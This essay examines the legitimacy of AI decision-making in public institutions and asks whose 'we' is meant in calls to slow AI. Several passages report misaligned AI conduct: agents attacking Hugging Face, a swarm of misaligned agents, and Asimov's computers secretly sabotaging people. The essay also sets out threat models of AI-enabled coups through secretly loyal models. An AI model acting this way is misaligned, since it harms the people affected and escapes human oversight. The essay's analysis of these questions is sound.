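Planted errors and lost skills matter because AI systems are sometimes wrong. But suppose the town's planning software became right more often than its nine-member committee ever was. A resident applies to build a ground-floor bedroom for her father, who can no longer climb the stairs, and the software rejects the application because the site floods. The committee would have rejected it too, so any complaint she still has can't be about the result.

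Several philosophers and lawyers think she does have one, but they disagree about what she is missing. The disagreement matters in practice because a town could give her a full explanation without having a person decide her case, or the reverse.

### The old argument about rule by experts

The question is older than computers. The case for rule by experts runs as follows:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produced them.
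2. Some people know better than the rest which decisions those are.
3. Whoever knows better should therefore have the power to decide.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund is willing to grant the first two steps but rejects the third. Someone may know exactly how her neighbour should spend his wages and still have no right to spend them. Estlund thinks power over other people needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Experts may also share an unidentified bias that could do more harm than their knowledge does good.

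Danaher adapted this argument in 2016, replacing the experts with algorithms. He argued that a legitimate public procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and that algorithms threaten both. Experts can at least explain themselves to other experts, whereas nobody may be able to follow a system that has learned from millions of cases.

Estlund's reply works well against software that decides what the town should value, because such questions have no agreed answers that anyone could use to check its record. The reply is weaker against software that forecasts flooding, since the town can compare each forecast with what happened the next winter. But the software that refused the application also judged that a small chance of a flooded bedroom outweighed an old man's need for the room, and a good forecasting record doesn't support that judgement.

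Taking part in government can also change what people want. Schneier on Security's *AI Has a Democracy Problem* argues that government should not be treated as an information system, because people form their preferences while governing and officials shape policy as they carry it out. A planning officer who had to explain a refusal to a family in person might learn that a stairlift, which wasn't mentioned on the form, would make them just as happy.

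Most people take little part in public decisions. In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, Sorota describes a "paradigm of deference", in which citizens vote every few years and leave daily decisions to officials. She fears that this habit has prepared people to defer to machines. The habit also weakens Danaher's argument, because a resident who has never been to a council meeting loses little participation when software replaces the members, though she does lose the chance to turn up and change their minds.

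### Reasons that other people can check

The philosopher Seth Lazar starts from power instead of participation. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), he argues that people need to be able to tell whether those in power follow proper procedures and have the right to decide. They can't tell unless the powerful can explain their decisions and any software behind them. Lazar thinks the powerful owe this explanation to the whole political community as well as the person affected. The resident could check from her own file that her site floods, but the file wouldn't show her whether the software applies stricter standards to people who apply without an architect.

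Lazar's argument doesn't require a person to decide. If the council had properly authorised the software and townspeople could find out how it treats different applicants, the software might meet his conditions better than the committee does.

Human decisions are often opaque too. English juries give no reasons for their verdicts, and a judge may write careful reasons for a conclusion she reached by instinct. A language model can likewise write a persuasive refusal that has little to do with how it reached the result. In one respect the software is easier to examine than a committee that remembers the first application, because an investigator can resubmit the same application without the architect's name and see whether the answer changes. But the investigator needs access, and the council or its supplier may refuse it.

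### Someone who bears the weight of the decision

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that something would be missing even if the explanation were perfect and every human expert agreed with the machine. She is concerned with relationships that already carry duties, such as those between judges and defendants, doctors and patients, or fellow citizens. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

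1. People are entitled to respect simply as human moral agents, which philosophers call recognition respect.
2. In a decision that will change someone's life, showing this respect requires a person to bear the decision's moral weight. She must endorse the judgement for that particular individual, aware of what it will do to him.
3. An AI system can't do this, because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share the vulnerability that makes compassion possible.
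4. A judge who only reports a system's sentence therefore fails the defendant, even if she would have chosen the same sentence.

Susienka thinks the judge also loses something. Someone who has to apply a law personally keeps facing the question of whether it is a good one, and a society where fewer people face that question may become worse at answering it.

The third step is open to dispute, but Susienka has a second argument, that even a machine that could bear the weight would lack the relationship from which the judge's duty comes. The second step is more vulnerable, because many human decisions fail it. A magistrate with forty cases to hear before lunch may barely look at the defendants. Susienka could answer that the magistrate wrongs them too. That seems right, but it means that a right to a human decision would give people only a chance of being recognised.

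She also objects that AI judges people by statistics about others, but she goes too far in claiming that probability has no bearing on an individual case. A doctor who prescribes a drug relies on trials in other patients, and ignoring them would leave her own patient worse off. A better objection is that a defendant deserves someone who will look for whatever makes his case unusual.

She wants a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, which is a more modest conclusion than her argument might suggest. These cases would probably involve liberty, health or close relationships, but she would let the public decide which ones qualify. She accepts that people who have suffered from biased courts may prefer an AI judge, and doesn't propose to stop them. The bedroom for the resident's father is a borderline case.

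### What a whole institution might lose

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2026) focus more on the institution that makes a decision than on the person who receives it. They argue that law, universities and journalism can adapt because the people in them learn from one another, argue, and sometimes refuse to go along. They think AI weakens all of this. An experienced officer who hands her work to software has no successor to teach. A system that applies a rule automatically removes a chance for someone to question the rule. Colleagues who deal mostly with software get less practice at dealing with each other.

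Hartzog and Silbey's best example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false and disobeyed his orders to report an attack. Software might have spotted the error too, but they argue that its objection would carry less weight than Petrov's because software has nothing to lose by objecting.

They add that AI moves moral choices to an earlier stage, where fewer people see them. When software decides which medical bills an insurer will pay, much of the judgement passes from people who know about medicine to people who know about code. In the planning committee's case, someone decided how far flood risk should count against a family's needs, but probably while configuring the software rather than at a meeting the resident could attend.

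Their overall claim, that AI is a "death sentence" for civic institutions, is much harder to support. They say AI harms an institution both when it is wrong, because someone has to repair the damage, and when it is right, because staff lose skills. Both effects are plausible, but this reasoning counts AI as harmful however well it performs, so it can't show how large the harm is. They also cite a survey of workers who had received "workslop", AI output that creates work for whoever receives it. Of these workers, 42% saw the colleague who sent it as less trustworthy. The survey is evidence against careless use of AI, but it isn't much evidence about careful use.

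Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey's essay on how AI destroys institutions by asking what they are comparing AI's effects to. He argues that they describe courts and universities largely as they should work, while someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help. In a review for Jotwell, the law professor Paul Horwitz finds Perlman's question somewhat beside the point, because he values Hartzog and Silbey's essay for asking how AI affects people's commitment to institutions. But Horwitz also observes that this commitment was weakening before AI arrived, and suggests that AI is speeding up the decline.

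### Results, and a machine that people have authorised

Better results can matter a great deal to the people concerned. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues studied past decisions in New York City on whether to jail defendants before trial. They estimated that an algorithm that ranked defendants by risk could have cut the number jailed by up to 42% without any increase in crime. This was a simulation, and a court using the algorithm might have got different results. But if the estimate is roughly right, many people went to jail who could have gone home, and few of them would have accepted that in return for a judge's personal attention.

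Machines can also repeat human injustice. Susienka discusses COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending. It wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, although its owner disputes the criticism and whether the program is unfair depends largely on the definition of fairness used. The argument from results therefore supports using particular systems that have been shown to work well, but not preferring machines in general.

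Defenders of machine decisions can also appeal to consent. Elected governments let central banks set interest rates because they expect better results from specialists who don't have to win the next election. A town could give its planning software authority in the same way. Some people might welcome the idea. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which over half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI.

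A central bank is a demanding precedent, however, because parliament sets its aims, its governor has to answer questions in public, and a new law can take its powers away. Its authority rests on these arrangements at least as much as on its forecasts. Sorota recalls a story by Isaac Asimov in which four giant computers run the world economy very well and secretly sabotage the few people who work against them. People in the story get peace and prosperity, but they have none of the powers over the machines that people have over a central bank.

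Interest rates also apply to everyone, while a refused application or a prison sentence singles somebody out. A majority can fairly easily consent on everyone's behalf to a power that applies to all, but it is less clear that it can give up one defendant's claim to a human judge. The comparison with interest rates therefore supports letting a machine set general rules under supervision more than letting it judge individuals.

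### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

The machine has been right so far, but if it wrongly lets the resident build, and the bedroom floods with her father in it, she will want to know who is responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be no good answer. In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. Nobody can fully predict a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, so nobody is responsible for what it learns to do, and the machine can't take the blame.

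One reply is that using something unpredictable is itself a choice. An owner who lets a dangerous dog off the lead knows that it might bite someone, even if he can't predict whom. By this reasoning, the council is responsible if it knew that its software made serious errors and used it anyway. The argument is weaker if the software had been reliable for years and every check suggested that it still was. Even then, the council could compensate the family, since the law often makes people pay for harm without blaming them. The family might still want somebody to have been at fault, but human institutions don't always satisfy that wish either.

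The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described almost the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, who had to take over suddenly and, because of automation, had little practice flying by hand in such conditions.

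The legal scholar Karen Yeung, whom Susienka quotes, describes people in this position as "largely totemic humans whose central role becomes soaking up fault". Putting a person in charge of the software can hide a responsibility gap without closing it. If the chair of the planning committee signs forty drafts in a batch, her name is on the permission for the bedroom. But she didn't choose the software or decide how many drafts to approve at once, unless she voted for both.

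### A theorem about dividing responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove that once machines are autonomous enough, no acceptable way of dividing responsibility exists. Their theorem applies to loops in which people and AI systems influence each other, as when an officer corrects a system's drafts and the system adapts to her corrections. Each participant, human or machine, gets a share of the responsibility for an outcome. The shares must meet four conditions:

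1. Attributability: only participants who made a causal difference to the outcome have a share.
2. Foreseeability: nobody's share is greater than the probability she could have given the outcome, knowing what she knew and doing what she did.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one participant has more than a trivial share.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

They measure a system's autonomy by multiplying two fractions. One is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of hers. Let Λ be the lowest result for any AI system in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes arise only from the loop as a whole, and that no participant can foresee these with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the second condition, no share can then exceed 1 − Λ either. If the loop has n participants, their shares add up to at most

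n(1 − Λ).

Completeness requires the shares of responsibility to add up to 1, which is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n, a threshold called the "accountability horizon". For one officer and two AI systems, the threshold is two-thirds. If Λ is 0.7, the shares add up to at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Extra audits don't help unless they make the systems more predictable or less independent.

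The theorem follows easily from its conditions, but the second condition is hard to accept. Suppose a man loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins it, fires at a stranger and kills him. He could foresee the death with a probability of only one in six, so by the second condition he bears at most a sixth of the responsibility. Nobody else was involved, so nobody bears the rest. Yet any court would hold him wholly responsible. The condition therefore creates a responsibility gap even without a machine, so the gap in the theorem may come from the condition rather than from AI.

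The completeness condition also fits real organisations badly. When two people push a car off a cliff together, the law can hold each of them liable for the whole car. Employers answer for their employees' mistakes, and ministers answer for work in their departments that they have never seen. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge joint liability, and say that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. On this reading, the theorem shows that one strict method of assigning responsibility to individuals fails, which is a reason to use a different method.

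Staying below the horizon also doesn't mean that people answer for everything. Under the theorem, machines can hold shares of responsibility, so it can be "fully allocated" even if half of it goes to software that can't apologise, pay or resign. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems. As they say, this checks that their model is consistent, not that it describes any actual organisation. One of their invented examples is a government office in which officials review everything AI produces before acting, and the AI doesn't adapt to them in the same round of decisions. This office has no loop, so the theorem doesn't apply, however autonomous the software is. Yet an office much like it produced one of Europe's worst recent failures of accountability.

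### The Dutch childcare benefits

Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over their childcare benefit claims. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. The software played a narrower part than Hartzog and Silbey suggest when, citing a book by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, they summarise the case as one in which AI falsely accused 30,000 parents.

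The authority automated the choice of whom to investigate. From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for the risk that they were wrong, partly on the basis of whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they weren't told why an application had scored highly. Officials also found suspects without the model, for instance by investigating every family that used a particular childcare agency.

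People made the other decisions. Officials read the law so strictly that parents who couldn't prove they had paid a small part of the childcare costs themselves had to return a whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until 2019. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that ministers, officials, parliament and the courts had all contributed to the injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

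Everyone involved could point to someone else. An official could say that the system had selected the family and the law required full repayment. The judges could cite the law, and ministers could cite the judges. This wasn't a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because the harshest part of the process was entirely predictable. The model made matters worse by adding a suspicion that nobody could explain and that parents therefore couldn't answer.

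The case counts against the view that human decisions protect people. Susienka hopes that when judges hear appeals like the parents', someone will feel the weight of the decision and question the law, but for years these judges upheld the law. Lazar's demand for explanation might have achieved more, since an official who had to explain the scores in public would have had to mention citizenship.

### A human decision or a human signature

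Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law permits or to which the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

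The obvious way to avoid Article 22 is to have a person approve whatever the machine produces, but the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023. A lender had refused a woman credit after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender decided. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same year, an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber's dismissals of drivers were automated decisions, because its staff's involvement was little more than symbolic.

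In these rulings, the courts examined what the person contributed to the decision, not just whether they signed it. But the rulings might not have helped the Dutch parents. The model's score led to an investigation, and officials then demanded documents and applied their own rule, so a court could reasonably have found that people made the final decision.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, which include many that assess claims for public benefits, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. The Act separately requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most high-risk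 systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that oversight is possible, but it doesn't give the person affected a right to a human decision, and a trained official who can override the system may still have only two minutes for each case.

In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used software to help reject over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If it is accurate, a qualified person with full authority to overrule the software signed every rejection, yet hardly any of the patients had their claims decided by a human.

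California's 2026 ban on AI making firing decisions alone raises the same problem. On a literal reading, the AI has not decided alone if a manager reads its recommendation and clicks "confirm". How much the ban protects an employee will depend on whether anyone asks what the manager knew about her when he clicked.

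## Who is included when people say "we"?

A law that reserves a decision for people doesn't settle which people make it. The California manager who clicks "confirm" and the employee he dismisses are both human, but only the manager has a say. Similarly, nobody can assess the claim that "we" are losing control to machines without knowing who had control before.

### One word for six groups

In writing on AI, "we" can mean the human species, the citizens of a country, the members of an institution, the people who own and build AI, or successive generations, including people not yet born. A few writers also use it for humans and AI systems together. "Humanity" is hardly more precise. KunYuan, who founded a small AI lab in Singapore, points out that its meaning shifts between a biological population, the sum of people's preferences, the bearers of rights and an open-ended future potential.

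"We can always switch it off" is true of some of these groups and false of others. In the town whose planning software drafts every decision, it depends on who is speaking:

| Who "we" are | Can they switch the software off? |
|---|---|
| The company that runs it | Yes, within minutes |
| The council | It can stop using it, if somebody can still assess applications |
| The town's voters | Only by electing councillors who will |
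| The human species | No, because it has no procedure for deciding anything |
| Future residents | Not yet, and by then nobody may remember how to do the work |
| The officers and the software together | Only if the software goes along with it |

Even the top row has exceptions. If a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies.

"We should stop" assumes even more, because a group can only follow that instruction if it can act as one. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), the presenter Luisa Rodriguez cites a finding that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. She adds that the people building it and many politicians agree, and asks why "we" aren't slowing down. Part of the answer is that these people, like the two visitors to the Taj Mahal, want the same thing but have no way to decide it together.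 Companies that slow down alone also lose customers to those that don't.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories warn that AI research may accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace deliberately.

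The "we" who make this request are the employees. The "our" in "our ability" seems to cover everybody, although hardly anyone outside the companies has control over these systems now. The signatories also write that "industry, government, and society at large" may need the option to buy time, but don't say which of them would decide to use it.

Most of the signatories couldn't set the pace even at their own company. According to a rough count that Mowshowitz quotes, they made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the day of publication, shows 1,134 signatories. Almost a quarter of this "we", 267 people, were listed anonymously.

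The signatories also disagree with one another, as The Decoder observed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies have to coordinate to slow down if people are to survive, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy signed but opposes stopping. This doesn't make the request insincere, since people can share an intention for different reasons. But they agreed only on preparing to slow down, and the letter offers no guidance on when a government that built the tools should use them.

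Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that "emerging risks" in the letter could mean either today's security breaches or machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, replied that the ambiguity was deliberate because a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures. He is probably right, and the letter shows how more people can join a "we" when its statement leaves out what they disagree about.

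Another employees' letter addressed people who could act on it directly. Under the slogan "We Will Not Be Divided", nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their own companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). These employees have some leverage because their companies need their work, but they would lose that leverage if AI came to do most of it.

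The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" turned to the government because the companies couldn't solve the problem alone. In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together. In a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), they said coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. Each group may be right that it can't act alone, but each was also waiting for someone else to start.

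### Who Amodei means by "we"

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. His central sentence is "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Only AI companies improve the models, so this "we" must be the companies. Yet his plan has three steps, and they call on different groups:

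1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. This needs government support, because competitors who agree to hold back may be breaking competition law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

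The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company, who could take the first step, endorsed Amodei's essay within two days, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The third step requires both the United States and China. Within three days, President Trump had rejected a slowdown and called fear of AI a "hoax". In China, the state-run Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The two governments have since arranged a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but they are still a long way from agreeing on a speed.

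Even among the companies, agreement didn't create a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense. Anthropic made its promise unilaterally and OpenAI made a matching one, so either can withdraw without asking the other. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks all the proposals benefit Anthropic and expects the company to revise them if they get in its way. Amodei compares the evaluators to the officials regulators place inside banks. Karpf answers that those officials have power because the law puts them there, and that evaluators paid a fifth of an Anthropic salary would end up applying for jobs at Anthropic.

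A plan isn't bad just because it suits its author. Karpf's stronger point is that the companies would decide how far anyone may check them. But he proposes government enforcement instead, and in September 2026 the American government did not want to slow the companies down.

Amodei does write that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that a slower pace would give people time to deliberate. In his plan, though, the public acts only through its governments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar distinction in a remark quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He said that "we" may have to pace development so that "society" has time to harden, where "we" means the companies that act and "society" means everyone else, who adapts.

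In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He adds that if he and his colleagues came to think AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". The passage makes sense if "we" first means the democracies and then Anthropic, which can stop its own work whenever it likes but can't stop anyone else's by doing so. If "we" means the same group throughout, he seems to promise something he has just called infeasible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the essay relies on too small a group. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the "we" probably has to include China.

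### Did most people ever run their institutions?

A sociologist might find it naive to worry about losing control to AI, because most people never had that control. In *Political Parties* (1911), Robert Michels studied European socialist parties, which were devoted to equality, and found small groups of leaders running them. The leaders had the expertise, controlled the party newspapers and knew how to manage a meeting, while most members rarely attended one. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy. If he was right, most people have never run the organisations they belong to.

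The best-known statistical evidence comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics*, by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy, then checked whether the government made each change within four years. For each proposed change, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people with higher incomes than 90% of the population, and recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups.

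When Gilens and Page held the other groups' positions constant, the views of middle-income people had almost no effect on which policy changes were adopted, although they seemed to matter when considered alone. A change had about an 18% chance of adoption if only a fifth of affluent people supported it, and about a 45% chance if four-fifths did. The chance stayed at about 30% no matter how many middle-income people supported the change.

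Critics replied that the rich and the middle class want much the same things. When both groups favor a policy, its adoption can't show which group had influence. Simulations by Omar Bashir (2015) suggest that the method tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income people. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%.

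Gilens and Page answered that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too have "democracy by coincidence". The distinction is a good one, but the overlap in opinions makes it hard to measure how much of ordinary people's apparent influence is real. The study is reasonable evidence that affluent Americans and organised interests have more influence than ordinary Americans, but much weaker evidence that ordinary Americans have none.

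Even if ordinary people have very little influence, they could still lose it. Gilens and Page measured influence on particular policies, but people can also vote out a government, refuse to cooperate with it, or move away. Democracy by coincidence also has some value. The officials who decide on a town's water supply usually drink the water, and their children use its roads. A resident with no influence over them benefits because they need some of the same things she does. Software doesn't have these needs, so replacing the officials with it could remove this protection even though she never controlled them.

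The sociological objection does set a lower baseline. Anyone who claims that AI has disempowered a town's residents should compare their influence now with what they actually had before, which may have been limited to sending a letter of objection and voting every four years.

### Losing to machines or to a few people

Tristan Harris, a technology campaigner, says that "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". Steven Boykey Sidley, who quotes him in Daily Maverick, a South African news site, wants a vote on the matter but admits he has no idea what the question on the ballot would be. Six is a rhetorical figure, since the heads of AI companies still depend on investors, courts and thousands of employees. But Harris is worried about people taking power from other people, so his worry would remain even if every machine obeyed its owner perfectly.

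*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a few people might use AI to seize power. Anyone who tries to seize a country today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals can defeat the attempt. AI could remove that need in several ways. A head of state might replace officials with systems personally loyal to him. Someone at an AI company might build a secret loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. Or a small group might have sole access to systems that are far better than anyone else's at strategy or hacking.

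Kulveit and colleagues' argument also begins with institutions that no longer need people's cooperation, but the two scenarios differ in who has real authority afterwards. A dictator with an obedient machine army is still a person, so others can bargain with him, and he will eventually die. Gradual disempowerment may leave nobody in charge to bargain with. However, it may also leave courts and elections in place for people to use, whereas a dictator has strong reasons to abolish them.

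One can also lead to the other. Suppose a minister replaces 5,000 officials with software that carries out her orders. Each replacement may be an ordinary way to save money, but together they remove 5,000 people who might have refused an illegal order. Her power grows at first. But she now learns about the country from the software's reports and chooses among the options it drafts, with no officials left to tell her what it omitted. The software could end up directing her actions, as the clever slave in Wiener's example directed those of his Roman master.

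A few closely supervised laboratories might be easier to keep safe, but they would also concentrate power. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes this as a choice between "small-coalition" and "large-coalition" thinking. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who wants to preserve a plan in which careful companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of their rivals as they can, then use their lead to make it safe. Buterin argues that in practice this is the same plan that people who openly want to dominate would follow, because both rely on the idea that "we are the good guys". He says he has only medium confidence in his view.

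A serious argument for Alexander's plan is that if somebody is going to build the technology anyway, it may matter a great deal whether they care about safety. But outsiders have no reliable way to tell a careful group from one that only thinks it is careful, and they would have to live with the result either way.

### Who decides who "the people" are?

In 1956 the constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings called it ridiculous to settle such questions by letting the people decide, because "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people". Philosophers call this the boundary problem. In Ireland's 1918 election, for example, Sinn Féin, which wanted independence from Britain, won 73 of the island's 105 seats, but unionists won most of the seats in the north-east. Whether "the people" wanted independence depended on whether one counted the island as a whole or counted the north-eastern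 counties separately. A vote on where to draw the line wouldn't have settled this, since someone would first have had to decide who could vote.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026) recalls the passengers who voted, on 11 September 2001, before they tried to retake their plane from hijackers. It calls for American voters to likewise take control of AI from the companies. It was obvious who should vote on the plane, but if AI endangers everyone, American voters are only a small part of those at risk. A 2025 statement against superintelligence, which had over 50,000 signatories according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, calls for a ban that lasts until there is "strong public buy-in", but the quoted text doesn't specify which public.

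One proposal is to include everyone whose interests a decision affects. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, Robert Goodin (2007) points out that this is circular, because who is affected depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes. He avoids the circularity by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means giving almost everybody a vote on almost everything. He accepts that this points towards world democracy or, failing that, strict limits on what a smaller electorate may do to outsiders.

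However, being affected by a decision can't always be enough to give someone a say in it. Robert Nozick gave the example of a woman who receives four marriage proposals. Her choice will greatly affect all four men, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it.

The main alternative is to include only those who are subject to the rules, because the law can force them to obey. This excludes the disappointed suitors and works fairly well for a planning committee, but it works badly for decisions about the pace of AI. An American law on training AI models would bind companies in America, so a teacher in Nairobi would have no say in it, even if the models later replaced her. Goodin's principle would give her as much say as a Californian.

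Future people also count as affected, and may one day be subject to rules that people make now. They can't vote, so at most someone can speak for them. But people alive today can avoid decisions that their descendants couldn't reverse, and preserve the skills their descendants would need to reverse other decisions.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI laboratories and governments. This would give something like the whole species a voice. Someone would still have to decide what counts as representative, and the assembly's decisions would have no effect unless the companies or governments it was independent of cooperated.

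Neither principle automatically gives AI systems a vote. Retraining a system affects it, but a thing can be affected without having interests, as a bridge is when it is demolished. Under laws like the EU's AI Act, the companies that provide and use a system are subject to the rules, not the system itself. In *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence?*, Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg (2022) argue that a voter must also be either an agent or something whose treatment matters for its own sake.

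### Should AI systems count among "us"?

An AI system can have a place in society without belonging to "us". Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues count some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises, because these systems shape information, coordinate behaviour and affect who gets what. They stress that this classification describes what the systems do and doesn't make them persons. On their account, people should check and balance a powerful AI system much as they do a large company.

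The case for going further usually starts from interests. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue as follows:

1. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, there must be some relevant difference between them.
2. There could be AI systems that don't differ from human beings in any relevant way.
3. Those systems would deserve the same consideration as human beings.

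Being made of silicon or having been designed doesn't seem to be a relevant difference in itself. But the second step is about possible systems, so the argument doesn't show that any existing system qualifies.

Having interests does not automatically bring a vote. The law protects the interests of children and dogs without letting them vote. But John Stuart Mill warned in 1861 that the interests of excluded people are always in danger of being overlooked, which was a good argument against telling women that their husbands would vote on their behalf. If some AI systems turned out to have interests and could understand politics, it would be a good argument for giving them a vote too.

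Some writers are prepared to let machines replace people altogether. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines "mind children" and thought people should give them every advantage, then bow out when humans had nothing left to contribute. The economist Robin Hanson (2023) argues in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* that people's biological descendants will also have values that seem strange today. If that is acceptable, he sees no special reason to fear strange values in machines, which inherit much of human culture.

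In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the computer scientist Richard Sutton gave an argument that such a succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view that prevails.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Sutton's first step is that no "we" exists that could prevent the succession. The history of the two texts on pacing gives this some support, although countries have agreed to limit nuclear tests without sharing a point of view. The fourth step, which links intelligence to power, is weaker. The cleverest people in a country seldom run it, and Weber's experts often served rulers who knew less than they did. Intelligence helps people gain power, but so do law, loyalty and numbers. Even if the succession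 were inevitable, that wouldn't make it good. Sutton thinks people can choose whether to regard the machines as offspring to be proud of or as strangers.

Many people would reject the comparison with offspring. Parents usually hand over to children they have raised, a little at a time, and keep a vote until they die. Machines could replace people who are still alive and never agreed to it. The claim to govern oneself also doesn't depend on being good at it, as Estlund argued about experts. A badly run town may still object if a better-run neighbour takes over, and it could object to a machine on the same grounds. Moravec might reply that he is thinking of people who no longer want the job. But anyone who says "we should bow out" is again assuming a group that can decide for everyone, and in practice a few companies might decide by building the successors.

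Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, rejects the premise that AI systems are moral agents. She uses List and Pettit's conditions for holding an agent responsible. The agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and have the control needed to choose between them. A language model might meet the first two conditions, but Dai doubts that it has the required control. She prefers to see an AI system as the outcome of a political process in which people with conflicting aims settle how it will behave. On that view, giving the system a vote would in effect give a second vote to the people who prevailed in that process.

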